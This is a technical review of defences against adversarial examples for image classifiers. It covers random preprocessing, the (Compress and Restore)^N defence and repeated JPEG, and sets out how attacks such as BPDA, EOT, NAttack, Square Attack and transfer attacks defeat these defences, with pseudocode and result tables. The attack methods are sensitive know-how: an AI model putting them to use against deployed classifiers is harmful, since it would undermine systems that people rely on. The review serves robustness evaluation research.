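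The defence also does worse than adversarial training. On the same Imagenette task, two adversarially trained networks kept 37% and 33% accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, the random defence kept 29.9%, and training it on adversarial images raised this to 41.3%, but the two adversarial training methods reached 45.3% and 46.9% without any random transformations.

### When ordinary PGD is enough

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) re-attacked defences that earlier work had broken with averaged gradients, this time using a single random draw per step. Apart from the number of draws, they changed only the number and size of the steps. BaRT had enough randomness to hinder the attack, but most of the defences did not.

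| Defence | Gradients with averaging | Success | Gradients without averaging | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping (Guo and colleagues) | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activations | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detection with random noise | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

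200 gradients cover at most 1.6% of the 12,528 patterns that random resizing and padding can produce. Most patterns are evidently similar enough that a perturbation built on a few works on the rest. Ordinary PGD also averages over the patterns implicitly, because each step uses a new random draw and the errors of successive steps partly cancel. Smaller steps strengthen this effect.

The fourth defence in the table is deterministic and uses a discontinuous function inside the network. It is in the comparison only because the earlier attack relied so heavily on averaging over random nearby points to obtain a smoother gradient.

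Gao and colleagues also examined when EOT becomes worthwhile. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, or about 127 brightness levels, and ran a targeted attack with 1,000 gradients per image. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of images with ten draws at each of 100 steps, and on 34.8% with one draw at each of 1,000 steps. Averaging therefore added only 5.5 percentage points, and the noise was strong enough to lower clean accuracy considerably. An evaluation that reports only a complicated attack can make a defence look better than it is, since a simple attack may do nearly as well.

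### What retraining takes back

A defence with a lot of randomness damages clean images, so its designers usually retrain the classifier on transformed ones. Gao and colleagues argue that this undermines the defence. Retraining raises clean accuracy by moving the classifier F towards what they call invariance, where F(t(x; θ)) = F(x) for every image x and every draw of θ. If F is fully invariant, the transformation never changes its answer, so an adversarial example for F also fools the defended system.

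They prove the trade-off in a toy model. Each data point is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The undefended classifier uses the sign of the number, and the attacker may move each point by 1. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and variance 1. Retraining then moves the decision boundary from 0 to 1 to correct for the average shift, and a majority vote over many draws removes the remaining noise.

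The first two columns of figures come from the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, and the last is their product.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct points that survive the attack | Share of all points that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Boundary moved | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
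| Boundary moved, majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The defence seems to raise robustness from 59% to 70%, and each step that restores clean accuracy reduces the gain. The last column shows that, at this budget, the share of all points that the classifier gets right both before and after the attack never changes. The apparent gain arises because the defence misclassifies more of the vulnerable points before the attack begins, which removes them from the count. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the robustness of such defences to the errors they introduce.

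To test the idea on real images, they applied up to six of BaRT's transformations in front of a ResNet-34 classifier for Imagenette. They ran the same 200-step attack, with a budget of 8/255, before and after fine-tuning the network on transformed images. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. Similarly, when they used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 or more, targeted attacks almost always failed against the original network but became much more effective after fine-tuning.

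This experiment leaves some doubt about how robust the defence was before fine-tuning. A network that ignores the transformation has similar gradients for every draw, which makes it easier to attack with one draw per step, as Gao and colleagues did. The defence may have been nearly as weak before fine-tuning, with adversarial examples that this attack could not find. The result is bad for the defender whether fine-tuning removed robustness or only made existing weakness easier to find. It also casts doubt on the benefit that Guo and colleagues found in retraining, which they measured with attacks that ignored the transformations.

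The theory applies less broadly than its simple form suggests, because the toy transformation treats clean and attacked points alike, whereas a cleaning step is supposed to leave clean images nearly unchanged and alter attacked ones. A classifier could therefore be invariant on clean images but not on adversarial ones. Gao and colleagues allow for this possibility and suggest that future defences aim for it. Compression and restoration are attempts to do so, but any success would come from removing the perturbation, which a defence with fixed settings could also do.

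### Repeated attempts

Robust accuracy usually measures one attempt per image, but an attacker facing a random defence can submit the same image again and may get a different result. Suppose an adversarial image has a 20% chance of fooling the defence on each try. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the attacker has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Resubmitting an image to a fixed defence doesn't help, because the result is the same every time.

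In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. If the defence classifies an image correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ. The attacker only needs to resubmit the same image and see the label each time, without using gradients or optimising the image further.

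Average robust accuracy does not show how much a random defence is weakened when an attacker can retry. A figure of 80% could mean that every image has a 20% chance of failing on each try, so ten tries reduce accuracy to 11%. It could also mean that a fifth of the images always fail and the rest never do, so retrying changes nothing. Taking a majority vote over many draws makes the outcome for each image more consistent, but retrying can still help the attacker. Lucas and colleagues tested a defence that votes over noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images and compared it with a version that always used the same noise. The random version was less robust to repeated attempts for every number of copies they tried, including the 100 used in the original defence.

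The right way to count a successful attack therefore depends on the application. *Stochastic Security* treats the average over all draws as the real classifier and requires an attacker to sample enough draws to be sure this average is wrong. This standard suits a system that votes over many copies. When a filter accepts unlimited uploads, an attacker may need only one lucky draw, and the ten-out-of-ten rule that Athalye and colleagues used is much stricter than necessary.

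Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness had been protecting these defences from gradient attacks. PGD did about equally well against the fixed and random versions of the voting defence once it used five or more noisy copies. Randomness also made almost no difference to a defence that cleans images with an energy-based model, a network that scores how natural an image looks. But it did help a diffusion-based defence, which kept 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 88% with fresh noise. Cycling through three fixed patterns also gave 88%, so the defence needed very little variety to get the benefit. Tramèr and colleagues similarly concluded from the defences they broke that randomness rarely helps unless the design uses it in a principled way.

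### Where randomness does help

Randomised smoothing is the clearest principled use of randomness. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions. If one class wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 size, however it is found, can change the result of the full vote. The guarantee requires fresh noise to estimate the vote, so it doesn't apply to a fixed set of noise patterns, although Lucas and colleagues found the fixed version just as hard to attack in practice. Smoothing also lowers accuracy on clean images. The ResNet-50 networks that Gao and colleagues used scored 67% on ImageNet with a noise level of 0.25 and 57% with 0.5, compared with 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50 without noise.

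Random settings also hinder attackers who cannot compute gradients and must estimate them from the system's outputs. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts random preprocessing among the standard defences against such attacks, but notes that it can change the classification of clean images. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao and colleagues accept that random preprocessing helps against these attacks, especially when the attacker can make few queries, but report no evidence that it works against white-box attackers.

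They see more promise in choosing randomly between independent ways of solving the same task. For example, a speech recogniser might be able to identify a keyword from any of several frequency bands. If a perturbation to one band doesn't affect the others, the attacker has to spread the perturbation budget across all of them, while the classifier still performs well on each. JPEG quality settings are only partly independent in this sense, since Shin and Song built a single perturbation that worked at several of them.

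## The (Compress and Restore)^N defence and its white-box results

Ferrari and colleagues designed (Compress and Restore)^N mainly to resist BPDA. They accept that existing attacks can beat a defence that relies on just one of a non-differentiable step, randomness or a very deep computation, but argue that combining all three makes the attack harder. JPEG compression is non-differentiable, its quality factor is random, and repeating the compression and restoration makes the computation deep.

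### One run of the defence

The defence processes each image as follows:

```
repeat 3 times:
    q = random quality factor from 20 to 60
    x = JPEG(x, q)                        # compress and decode
    r = whichever of 20, 40 and 60 is closest to q
    x = output of the AR-GAN trained at quality r, given x
return f(x)
```

The classifier f stays unchanged, and the three AR-GANs repair JPEG damage. A run that draws qualities of 27, 52 and 41 uses the restorers for 20, 60 and 40, in that order. If every quality is equally likely, the restorer for quality 40 handles about half of all rounds and the other two about a quarter each. Three rounds have 27 possible sequences of restorers, and two runs on the same image use the same sequence about one time in 19.

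Choosing the quality at random also moves JPEG's rounding boundaries. The step size for S(0, 0), the coefficient that sets a block's average brightness, is 40 at quality 20, 20 at quality 40 and 13 at quality 60. The table shows how three values of this coefficient decode.

| Coefficient | Quality 20 | Quality 40 | Quality 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 (clean) | 40 | 40 | 52 |
| 51 | 40 | 60 | 52 |
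| 61 | 80 | 60 | 65 |

Raising the coefficient from 47 to 51 changes the decoded value only at quality 40. To change it at all three qualities, the attacker has to raise the coefficient above 60, which brightens the block by less than two levels. Random quality therefore forces the attacker to make a larger change, but for a coefficient like this one, that change is still well within a budget of 8/255.

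### The argument for switching restorers

An attacker who has all the weights can backpropagate through any AR-GAN exactly. Ferrari and colleagues argue that the resulting gradient is "likely to be invalid" by the next attack step, because it was computed through the restorers used in one run and the defence has since drawn new qualities and new restorers. They consider this switching of weights the main new idea in their defence.

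They make a similar argument about EOT. They concede that a random quality factor would not stop it, because JPEG is deterministic once the quality is fixed, so averaging over qualities gives a useful gradient. But they argue that each set of restorer weights defines its own distribution of images, so the attacker must average over several distributions. An adversarial image would have to lie where the restorers' manifolds overlap, and such images should be harder to find.

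The argument about EOT is weaker than it sounds, because the quality factor determines which restorer the defence uses, so the weights are part of the random draw. In the formula for EOT, θ can range over the three quality factors and their restorers, and the gradient of the average loss is still the average of the gradients. The attacker has all three networks and can sample from them exactly as the defender does.

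Switching could make the average gradient slow to estimate if the gradients from different draws disagree strongly, as they did in the random defences that Sitawarin and colleagues attacked. The three restorers should produce similar outputs for a given image because they all learned to reproduce the same kind of photograph, but their gradients may still be very different. Ferrari and colleagues did not measure how well the gradients agree.

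Ferrari and colleagues do not claim that their defence stops BPDA completely. Restored images still lie on the manifold of a generative model, and Athalye and colleagues showed with Defense-GAN that adversarial examples exist on such a manifold. Ferrari and colleagues count a defence as effective if it prevents misclassification or forces the attacker to make changes that people can easily recognise.

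### Adding one part at a time

To measure what each part contributes, Ferrari and colleagues ran BPDA on 200 ImageNet images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. The attack treated JPEG as the identity in the backward pass and did not average over draws. Each step was 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness level, and the attack stopped once it reached a budget of 16/255 or 200 steps.

With JPEG alone, BPDA broke the defence at every quality that kept clean accuracy high. Quality 5 resisted the attack better but greatly reduced clean accuracy. Compressing the image three times at quality 40 worked no better than compressing it once. At that quality, JPEG rounds a coefficient of 47 to 40 when the step size is 20, and a second pass leaves it at 40. Apart from small effects such as clipping, later passes at the same quality don't change the image, so the identity function approximates three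 passes as well as it approximates one.

Drawing a new JPEG quality for each pass raised accuracy under attack, but not enough to make JPEG a good defence by itself. Different qualities have different quantisation step sizes, so a later pass can round values that an earlier one left unchanged.

With the compression quality fixed at 5 or 10, adding a restorer improved accuracy under strong perturbations, but the classifier still made too many mistakes on clean images. At higher qualities, clean accuracy was almost perfect, but the attack succeeded more easily. Three rounds of compression and restoration at quality 40 did slightly better than one, but accuracy was still only about 25% at 8/255. Repetition may help here, though it did not for JPEG alone, because the restorer adds new detail that the next compression can change.

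With random quality and matching restorers, accuracy rose to 80.3% at 8/255 and 59.4% at 16/255. This increase is the main evidence for switching restorers. However, the comparison both makes the quality random and changes the restorer's weights to match, and random quality had already helped without a restorer.

Ferrari and colleagues say they could not vary the quality without changing the AR-GAN, because they had trained each AR-GAN for a specific quality. They could have trained a single restorer on a mixture of qualities and used it for every quality drawn. Or they could have fixed the quality at 40 and chosen among the three restorers at random, though some would have been poorly matched to that quality. Without such a test, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from switching weights.

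They also found the attack's perturbations easier to spot against the full defence, where the attack produced small cross-shaped patterns, than against JPEG, where it produced more uniform noise. They supported this with a few example images but did not test whether people or a detector could reliably recognise the patterns.

### The main BPDA and EOT tests

The main tests used the full set of 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. For EOT, Ferrari and colleagues ran the defence ten times at each attack step and averaged the gradients. The table gives accuracy at 8/255 and then at 16/255.

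| Attack | Quality | ResNet-50 | DenseNet | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | Fixed at 40 | 31.7% / 8.9% | 28.4% / 8.6% | 24.9% / 6.3% |
| BPDA with EOT | Random | 91.4% / 77.7% | 90.1% / 77.4% | 87.4% / 74.4% |
| BPDA | Random | 86.5% / 60.1% | 87.2% / 56.9% | 84.1% / 57.1% |
| BPDA, identity for the whole defence | Random | 89.2% / 66.3% | 89.5% / 62.8% | 88.9% / 72.5% |

EOT makes no difference when the quality is fixed, because the defence then contains nothing random. All ten draws give the same gradient, and the attack is ordinary BPDA. Accuracy fell to 31.7% at 8/255 and 8.9% at 16/255, which shows that three rounds of compression and restoration still leave the attacker with a usable gradient. Average compression strength probably explains little of the gain from random quality, because the fixed quality of 40 is the middle of the random range.

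Against the random defence, averaging gradients over ten draws (EOT) made the attack weaker. With ResNet-50, accuracy was about 5 points higher under EOT than under BPDA alone at 8/255, and about 18 points higher at 16/255. Ferrari and colleagues see this as evidence that an attacker cannot easily estimate an average over several restorers. That difficulty would explain a small benefit from averaging, but not a weaker attack, because the mean of ten independent draws is a less noisy estimate of the same gradient than a single draw.

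Something else in the attack probably caused the difference. If the attack used the usual cross-entropy loss, draws that already fooled the classifier may have dominated the average, as Sitawarin and colleagues found with other random defences. A few draws with unusually large gradients could have had a similar effect. PGD with a single draw avoids this problem because it uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a large gradient moves the image no further than a small one.

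The stopping rule may also have favoured the noisier attack. Ferrari and colleagues ran their white-box attacks until the perturbation reached the budget. With the step size from the 200-image tests, an attack whose gradient kept the same sign would reach 8/255 after 31 steps and 16/255 after about 63. A noisy gradient changes sign more often, so the image moves away from the original more slowly and the attack gets more steps. Either attack may have been too short, as 40-step attacks were against the random defences that Sitawarin and colleagues tested.

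Ferrari and colleagues also considered an attacker who ignores the restorers' weights and treats the whole defence as the identity function in the backward pass. As they expected, this attack was weaker than BPDA with exact gradients through the restorers. The difference for ResNet-50 was 3 points at 8/255 and 6 points at 16/255. For MobileNet, it reached 15 points at 16/255.

This result does not fit well with the argument for switching weights. The identity has no weights, so changing the restorer can't make its derivative out of date. The weights in the backward pass therefore can't be why the attack failed on most images, although the random draws still change the image that reaches the classifier, and so the classifier's own gradient. The attack also did better than EOT with exact gradients through every restorer in five of the six comparisons, the exception being MobileNet at 8/255.

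Under BPDA with a budget of 8/255, the full defence was 80.3% accurate in the experiment on 200 images and 86.5% accurate in the one on 1,000, with the same type of classifier. A gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 25, so the attack's settings may have differed. At 16/255, the two results agree to within a percentage point.

For comparison, Ferrari and colleagues list bit-depth reduction, image quilting and total variance minimisation, all with 0% accuracy under BPDA. They also list the 60% that Liu and colleagues reported for the strongest version of Feature Distillation, but that test used different images and a different classifier, so the comparison is weak evidence about which defence is stronger. Neither group tried a differentiable JPEG, which might have given a better gradient than the identity at low quality.

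All these figures appear to count one run of the defence per image. Ferrari and colleagues do not report how often the attack succeeds for each image, so it is unclear how much an attacker would gain from the repeated attempts that Lucas and colleagues studied.

### Minimum-change attacks and the cost on clean images

Ferrari and colleagues also tested the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, which search for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the classifier's prediction. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy. The Carlini-Wagner columns are for two ℓ2 limits in the paper's own normalised units, whose exact definition is uncertain.

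| Defence | No attack | Carlini-Wagner, 0.005 | Carlini-Wagner, 0.01 | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16.4% | 7.1% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 40 | 99.4% | 52.2% | 33.9% | 12.2% |
| Full defence | 98.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% | 88.8% |

The full defence does far better than JPEG alone, but these attacks are poorly suited to a random defence. As with Defense-GAN, they move images only just across a class boundary, so small differences between runs of the defence can return them to the correct class. An attacker who expected random settings would push images further past the boundary and average over many random draws. Ferrari and colleagues don't describe doing either for these two attacks.

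They also fixed the Carlini-Wagner constant c at 0.1 for all images, because this value produced perturbations between the two ℓ2 limits. The original attack searches for a suitable constant, which matters when some images need a larger change than others. DeepFool has no adjustable budget, so the 88.8% result against it does not measure how the defence would do against somewhat larger changes.

Ferrari and colleagues compare their Carlini-Wagner result with that of ComDefend. Under that attack, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with their defence and by 16 points, from 77% to 61%, with ComDefend trained without adversarial images. The ComDefend figures come from its original paper, which used a different classifier and 1,000 random images, including ones the classifier got wrong before any attack. The gap is large, but the experiments differ too much to show how much of it comes from the defences.

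The defence seems to reduce accuracy on clean images only slightly. After three rounds of compression and restoration, the classifier misclassifies 1.2% of the images it originally got right. The figure is only 0.6% after a single JPEG pass at quality 40, so restoration does not fully make up for the damage from the two extra rounds and the lower qualities that the defence sometimes draws.

However, the JPEG figure is surprisingly good. Das and colleagues measured a fall from 75.6% to 71.5% with a similar ResNet at the same quality, so compression made their classifier get at least 5% of the images it had previously classified correctly wrong. At that rate, Ferrari and colleagues should have seen more than 50 errors on their 1,000 images, but they saw six, and chance cannot explain such a difference. Their images may have been easier than average, or they may have been resized and compressed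 differently. If the images were unusually easy, both the clean accuracy and the accuracy under attack would be lower on a random sample of correctly classified images.

### What repetition contributes

The N refers to the defence's repeated rounds, and later experiments with plain JPEG show that repetition can be misleading. In April 2025, Räber, Plesner and colleagues reported in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* that compressing an image several times greatly strengthens a compression defence. They attacked a ResNet-50 on Imagenette with ten steps of iterative FGSM. The attack used a differentiable version of JPEG at quality 25 and passed its gradient through every round.

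| Rounds of JPEG | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 29.0% | 21.1% | 16.9% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 43.9% | 36.8% | 30.3% |
| 3 | 99.4% | 82.6% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 95.3% | 92.7% | 89.4% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| 50 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Taken at face value, the table shows an almost perfect defence with no loss of accuracy on clean images. With 50 rounds, even doubling the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255 makes no difference.

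Other results in the same paper make that reading doubtful. An oblivious attack, which ignored the compression, left one round of JPEG with 98.5% accuracy at 8/255, so an attacker who computed gradients through all 50 rounds did no better than one who did not know about the defence. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack was still rising after 50 rounds of JPEG at quality 95, although that setting discards very little of an image and repeated passes should add little to the effect of the first.

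Ferrari and colleagues had also found that three rounds of JPEG at a fixed quality were no better than one. The two studies used different image sets and qualities, but they also computed the gradient differently. Ferrari and colleagues replaced JPEG with the identity in the backward pass, so their gradient stays the same size however many rounds there are. Repetition helped when the attack had to differentiate through every round.

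Repetition had a smaller effect on ELIC and HiFiC, two learned codecs that use neural networks to compress and reconstruct the image. With seven rounds at 8/255, accuracy rose from 11% to 41% for ELIC and from 16% to 39% for HiFiC. Räber and colleagues could not test more rounds because the gradient computation became too large. The images also deteriorated. After three rounds, the strongest ELIC setting they illustrated produced black and red artefacts, and HiFiC at its lowest quality lost most of the colour.

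Räber and colleagues tested the explanation in *Keep It Real*, published in August. They built attacks using fewer rounds of JPEG than the defence applied, then measured how well the resulting images worked against the full defence. The table shows results for ImageNet under PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Rounds in the defence | Rounds in the attack's gradient | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
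| 50 | 50 | 69.9% | 67.9% |
| 50 | 25 | 69.9% | 65.7% |
| 50 | 10 | 69.9% | 58.8% |
| 50 | 5 | 69.9% | 43.6% |
| 50 | 1 | 69.9% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 69.9% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 71.5% | 5.5% |
| 0 | 25 | 80.6% | 78.9% |

The same 50-round defence has 67.9% accuracy when the attack's gradient passes through all the rounds, but 7.1% when it passes through only one. A single round of defence gives 5.5%, so the other 49 add less than 2 points. Räber and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent benefit of repetition came from gradient masking, which makes gradients useless for an attack.

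The clearest evidence is the last row, which tests a classifier with no defence. Ordinary PGD would almost completely defeat this classifier, but when the attack computes its gradient through 25 rounds of JPEG, the classifier still gets 78.9% of the images right, compared with 80.6% without an attack. This gradient was too poor to produce adversarial images even without a defence, so an evaluation that used only it would make almost any defence look strong.

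### Why one round gives the better gradient

Athalye and colleagues compare repeated processing to an extremely deep network, in which gradients can vanish or explode. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of every round, so if most of them are close to zero, their product is much closer to zero.

Differentiable JPEG makes this problem unusually severe. Both studies used a smooth version of JPEG that draws on Shin and Song's work. The April study took its code from Kornia, an open-source image-processing library whose *Codec* documentation page also credits later work by Reich and colleagues. Shin and Song's formula replaces rounding with round(c) + (c − round(c))³, where c is a coefficient divided by its step size.

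Let d be the distance from c to the nearest whole number. The slope is 3d², and after one round the remaining distance is d³. The next round therefore starts much closer to a whole number, where the function is almost flat. If the quality stays the same and nothing else changes the coefficient, the combined slope after N rounds is

3ᴺ · d^(3ᴺ − 1)

For the earlier coefficient of 47 and a step size of 20, c is 2.35 and d is 0.35. The table shows the slope for this coefficient, for one on a rounding boundary, where d is 0.5, and for one whose c is closer to a whole number.

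| Distance d | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.035 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient is not by itself a problem. But the slopes shrink by very different amounts. After one round, the slope at a distance of 0.5 is twice the slope at 0.35, but after three rounds it is about 10,000 times as large. Almost all of the gradient then comes from the few coefficients nearest to a boundary, whether or not they matter most to the classifier. By the fifth round, even the largest slope in this calculation is about 3 × 10⁻⁷¹, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

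This calculation is only approximate for real images, because clipping and colour conversion also affect the coefficients between rounds. It still explains why accuracy under attack rises steeply between one and five rounds.

The one-round gradient works because the one-round defence is almost the same function as the 50-round defence. After the first pass, the coefficients are already close to multiples of the step size, so later passes change little. Clean accuracy falls only from 71.5% with one round to 69.9% with 50, which supports this. An image that fools the classifier after one pass will usually fool it after 50, so the attacker can leave out the later rounds with almost no loss and use a gradient that still points in a useful direction.

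This follows the same principle as BPDA, which can also help when a function is differentiable but has a poor gradient. Räber and colleagues apparently used the shorter version throughout the attack, whereas BPDA would run all 50 rounds in the forward pass. For plain JPEG, the choice between the two should make little difference.

### What carries over to restored images

The 50-round test used no restorer and did not randomly switch settings. Räber and colleagues cite (Compress and Restore)^N but did not attack it, so the fall from 67.9% to 7.1% shows only that repeating JPEG adds very little protection.

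The mechanism also differs. Ferrari and colleagues used the identity for JPEG, so their gradient did not pass through a series of nearly flat rounding functions. It passed through the AR-GANs, each of which adds a correction to its input. If Rᵢ is the Jacobian of the correction in round i, the backward pass computes

(I + R₁)ᵀ (I + R₂)ᵀ (I + R₃)ᵀ v

where I is the identity and v is the classifier's gradient at the restored image. Multiplying this out gives v itself plus seven terms that contain one or more of the corrections. Because v is always present, the gradient is less likely to vanish than in repeated JPEG. This fits the result for the fixed-quality version, where BPDA through all three rounds reduced accuracy to 31.7%.

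The correction terms could still make the gradient unreliable. They depend on which restorers the defence has drawn, and the products of two or three of them can magnify errors in each. The attack that used the identity for the whole defence removed all seven terms and kept only v. This avoided the unreliable products but also discarded all the information in the restorers' weights about how a change to the input affects the output.

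The closest evidence on repeated generative processing comes from Räber and colleagues' tests of CRDR, a learned codec that can add realistic detail when it reconstructs an image. The most effective version of this defence combined several rounds, strong compression and a high realism setting. Repetition helped modestly, whereas with JPEG it mainly hid the gradient. But the best attack on this version again used fewer rounds than the defence, so some of the defence's apparent robustness also came from a poor gradient.

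A similar attack on (Compress and Restore)^N would run all three rounds forwards with fresh settings, backpropagate through only one restorer, and average the gradient over many draws (EOT). Ferrari and colleagues tested exact gradients through all three restorers, with and without EOT, and the identity approximation without EOT. They did not test backpropagating through only some of the restorers, or the identity approximation with EOT, so their results don't show whether a simpler gradient would break the random version as it broke repeated JPEG.

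## Black-box attacks and signs of hidden gradients

Black-box attacks help check white-box results because they do not use the defence's gradient. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so white-box attacks should succeed at least as often. But a defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, and a black-box attack may then do better. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an undefended classifier with an extra step that rounds its output scores very finely. The gradient becomes zero or undefined, but an attacker can still estimate the slope by comparing the scores of two slightly different images.

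### Attacking without a gradient

A transfer attack builds adversarial images against a substitute network, then submits them to the real system. It relies on the two networks making the same mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues warn that networks trained from different starting weights can differ greatly internally, even if they share an architecture, and that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The attack becomes much stronger when the substitute is almost identical to the target but has a better gradient, and Tramèr and colleagues regard BPDA as an example.

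A score-based attack doesn't need a substitute model. The attacker submits altered images to the real system, reads the probability of each class, and uses the changes in those probabilities to choose the next alteration.

A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label. It can start from an image that the system already assigns to another class and find the class boundary by binary search along the line between that image and the original. It then moves along the boundary towards the original. According to Tramèr and colleagues, such attacks can do as well as gradient attacks if run until they converge.

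### NAttack and Square Attack step by step

Ferrari and colleagues tested their defence with two score-based attacks. NAttack looks for a probability distribution around the original image from which most samples are adversarial. In outline, it moves the centre μ of a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ:

```
μ = a starting point near the image
repeat for up to 300 rounds:
    draw 100 random directions ε₁ ... ε₁₀₀
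    for each i:
        Lᵢ = loss of the defended system at Π(μ + σ · εᵢ)
    rescale the 100 losses to mean 0 and standard deviation 1
    μ = μ + η / (100σ) · Σ Lᵢ εᵢ
```

The attack moves the centre towards directions that raised the loss and away from those that lowered it. The sum of these moves estimates the gradient of the average loss around μ, using only the scores from the queries. At these settings, the attack can use 30,000 queries per image.

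Square Attack does not estimate a gradient at all. It tries random changes and keeps those that help:

```
δ = a starting perturbation at the edge of the budget
best = loss of the defended system at x + δ
repeat for 5,000 queries:
    choose a square at a random position in the image
    δ' = δ with new values in that square, kept at the edge of the budget
    if the loss at x + δ' is higher than best:
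        δ = δ' and best = the new loss
```

The squares start large, at about a tenth of the image in Ferrari and colleagues' tests, and shrink as the search goes on.

### How random answers disturb the search

If a defence picks new random settings for every query, the same image can receive different scores. The attacker then cannot easily tell whether a score changed because the image was altered or because the settings were different.

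NAttack reduces this noise by averaging over 100 samples per round. But if the defence's random settings move the loss three times as much as the attack's own changes do, the variance of the losses is ten times what it would be without the randomness. The attack then needs about ten times as many queries for an equally good estimate.

Square Attack is more fragile because it compares each new loss with the best one so far. Suppose a useful square raises the loss by 0.01, while the random settings shift it with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 queries, chance will typically have raised the best loss by about 0.25. The attack then rejects most useful squares, because a gain of 0.01 cannot beat that loss without another lucky draw.

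Decision-based attacks have a similar problem. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, a ten-step binary search gets at least one wrong label about 40% of the time, and a single wrong label sends the search to the wrong part of the line.

An attacker can reduce the noise by submitting each candidate image several times and averaging the scores, which takes more queries but no new method. Ferrari and colleagues used the settings that the attacks' inventors suggested and do not describe averaging scores.

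### Results for (Compress and Restore)^N

Ferrari and colleagues gave both attacks access to the ResNet-50 classifier with the defence in place. The Square Attack budgets are plain ℓ2 distances. If the images have 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for this classifier, a distance of 5 corresponds to a typical change of about 3 brightness levels, and a distance of 10 to about 7.

| Defence | No attack | NAttack, 8/255 | NAttack, 16/255 | Square Attack, 5 | Square Attack, 10 |
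|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 40 | 99.4% | – | – | 5.9% | 0% |
| Full defence | 98.8% | 97.2% | 95.8% | 98.3% | 94.4% |

Neither attack lowers the full defence's accuracy by much. At the smaller budget, Square Attack lowers it by half a percentage point. Fixed-quality JPEG compression gives almost no protection against the same attack.

Randomness alone does not stop every query attack. For comparison, Ferrari and colleagues quote results from NAttack's inventors. The attack reduced accuracy from 77.8% to 3.5% with random resizing and padding, and from 79.1% to 4.5% with a denoising network. But ordinary PGD can break random resizing and padding with a single random draw per step, so this defence's randomness is probably too mild to hinder NAttack much either. The inventors may also have allowed more queries.

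The table does not separate the effect of restoration from that of randomness. Ferrari and colleagues could have separated them by running the same attacks on the defence with the quality fixed at 40. If accuracy stayed near 97%, restoration would explain much of the robustness. If accuracy collapsed, as it did under white-box attack, the scores in the table would mainly reflect the noise in the system's answers.

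The evaluation of Square Attack may also favour the defence. It took the images produced after 5,000 queries and ran the defence on them again with newly drawn settings. Many implementations of the attack stop working on an image as soon as the system misclassifies it once. If this one did, some images will have been misclassified only because of the settings drawn for that query, and then labelled correctly on the final run.

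### Transfer attacks on ComDefend and BaRT

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) left query attacks out of their study, noting that even slight random noise can defeat them. They instead used transfer attacks against nine defences, including ComDefend, BaRT and Feature Distillation.

The stronger attack adapts the substitute to the defence. The attacker submits training images to the defended system and trains the substitute, a small network, on the labels the system returns instead of the original ones. The attacker then shifts a copy of each image in the direction that most affects the substitute's score for its label, and asks the system to label the copies too. The number of images doubles from one round to the next, so an attacker who starts with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images uses 400,000 in the fourth and last round. The substitute has an ordinary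 gradient, so the attacker can run PGD or any other white-box attack on it. The weaker version trains the substitute on the original labels and never queries the defence.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the stronger attack, when the attacker has all the training images and tries to cause any misclassification. The number after BaRT is the maximum number of transformations.

| Defence | No attack | PGD | Iterative FGSM with momentum |
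|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 37.4% | 25.9% |
| ComDefend | 88.5% | 47.6% | 34.3% |
| Feature Distillation | 71.3% | 56.8% | 39.7% |
| BaRT, 1 | 85.7% | 54.3% | 39.8% |
| BaRT, 4 | 75.1% | 57.7% | 44.3% |
| BaRT, 10 | 48.7% | 49.2% | 38.2% |

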